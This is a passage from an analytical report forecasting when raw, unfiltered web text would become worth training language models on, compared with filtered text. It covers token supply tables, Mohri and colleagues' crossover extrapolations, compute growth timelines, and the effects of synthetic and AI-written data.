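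| Text | Share kept | Tokens | Four passes | Ten passes | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 240 trillion | 960 trillion | 2,400 trillion | $2.8 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Loose filter | 13% | 31 trillion | 125 trillion | 312 trillion | $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Strict filter, share in a small sample | 2.1% | 5.0 trillion | 20 trillion | 50 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
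| Strict filter, dataset as released | 1.6% | 3.8 trillion | 15 trillion | 38 trillion | $7 \times 10^{25}$ |

The strict filter has two rows because the published figures differ. Mohri and colleagues measured 2.1 percent on a sample of 670 million tokens, but they also describe the released dataset as about 1 percent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, which is 1.6 percent of this pool. Duplicates probably explain much of the gap, since a small random sample contains few for the filter to remove. The difference can matter for a model with a trillion parameters, which needs about 20 trillion tokens by the usual rule. Four passes over the filtered data would just supply that many at 2.1 percent, but not at 1.6 percent.

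Repeats beyond about four passes are worth much less than new text, so the ten-pass column overstates the supply. Four passes over the strictly filtered text would not provide enough data for a run as large as Grok 4's. The loosely filtered text could support a run about nine times as large, and the raw pool one about 550 times as large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute in the largest language-model runs grows fivefold a year. At that rate, dropping the loose filter would postpone the shortage by about two and a half years.

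Even that is generous, because at ordinary training lengths a token of raw text is worth less than a token of filtered text.

### When raw text might overtake filtered text

Mohri and colleagues tried to predict how much compute would make the whole raw pool better than its loosely filtered part. For a model with $M$ parameters and a pool of $m$ tokens, they defined $N^*(M,m)$ as the smallest number of training tokens at which the model trained on raw text beats the best result it could reach on filtered text. The compute at that crossing point is

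$$C = 6\,M\,N^*(M,m)$$

They measured crossings in pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Many combinations of model size and pool size have a crossing, so they needed a rule for choosing one per model. They tried two rules, one that trains on 600 tokens per parameter and one that makes exactly four passes over the pool. For each rule they fitted a power law, $C = a\,m^{k}$, and extended it to 240 trillion tokens. Both extrapolations gave about $10^{30}$ operations.

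The agreement offers limited reassurance because the two rules describe very different training runs. With 600 tokens per parameter, $10^{30}$ operations would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes over the pool. With only four passes, the same number of operations would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

The results also allow a rough estimate of $k$. The 1-billion-parameter model crossed over after about three passes through 2 billion tokens, or $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The forecast for Common Crawl is $10^{30}$ operations at 240 trillion tokens, which implies a $k$ of about 2, so a pool ten times as large needs about a hundred times the compute. The whole indexed web, with 510 trillion tokens, would need four or five times as much compute as Common Crawl.

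A training run of $10^{30}$ operations is 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's. The next table shows when the largest run would reach that size if it starts from Grok 4's level in December 2026.

| Growth per year | Reason for considering it | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | Top of Epoch AI's range for recent growth | 4.2 | Early 2031 |
| 5-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate | 4.7 | Second half of 2031 |
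| 4-fold | Bottom of the range | 5.5 | Mid-2032 |
| 2.9-fold | Training runs stop getting longer | 7.1 | Around the start of 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | Same growth as the computing power of new chips | 8.3 | Early 2035 |

The date could be earlier if a larger run has already happened in secret, or if the trend has continued since Grok 4's release in 2025. If the trend has continued, fivefold growth leads to $10^{30}$ in 2030. Epoch AI's forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030 puts the date at around 2031.

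The slower rates are plausible too. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Leading developers' compute has also been growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably still use less than half of that total, so they can increase their share for a while, but not indefinitely.

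Recent models may not be following the trend. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov guesses in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, that the company's next large run will use about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$. If developers can keep improving models without enormous runs, they may take much longer to reach the point where raw text becomes worth using.

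Raw text would probably become useful too late to prevent a shortage in any case. Villalobos and colleagues expect compute-optimal runs to use up the effective stock at about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, a twentieth of Mohri and colleagues' figure. If compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach the first figure almost two years before the second. In the meantime, developers could loosen their filters step by step or enlarge their models without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that larger models alone could match the benefit of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

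### What could break the forecast

The largest pool in the experiments would have to grow 24,000-fold to match Common Crawl, and the compute at the crossing point would have to grow more than a billionfold. The fits have $R^2$ above 0.99, but each rule gives only one point per model size, and Mohri and colleagues tested only a handful of sizes. They also extrapolated some of the crossings from runs that ended before reaching them.

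A small error in the exponent would not change the date much. If $k$ were off by 0.2, the compute at 240 trillion tokens would change by a factor of about eight, or little more than a year of growth at the recent rate. A change in the pattern itself would matter more. The smallest model in this part of the study stopped crossing over when the pool grew, and nobody knows whether something similar happens to very large models on very large pools. The comparison also covers only one filter, and a better one could push the crossing further away.

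The web is also changing. Mohri and colleagues' pool ends before 2023, so it contains little text written by AI, and they don't know whether a larger share would do harm. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report from early 2024 that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is more than remains of the entire pool after the loose filter, though most of it never reaches a public web page.

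Models that train repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the variety of human writing. If a few models write much of the new web, their mistakes, like those of the captioning models, may also recur across many pages, and adding more pages would not cancel them out. Fluent machine-written text would probably pass most quality filters, so both problems could affect filtered data as well as raw data.

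Developers can also generate training text, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. Mohri and colleagues see two possible effects on their forecast, depending on why raw text helps. If it helps because it contains useful information, good synthetic text would add to the supply of filtered text and raise the amount of compute at which raw text gives better results. If it helps mainly by making memorisation harder, synthetic text might do that better, and developers would then have no reason to go back to the raw crawl.

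Finally, the forecast is about average loss on fairly clean text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. However, the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A model could also cross over on average loss and still do badly at things that people seldom write down, such as where objects are in a scene.

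The forecast could also be too pessimistic because all the test text was in English. For a developer who wants a multilingual model, much of the non-English text that the filter rejects is useful from the start, so the raw pool might overtake the filtered one with far less compute.
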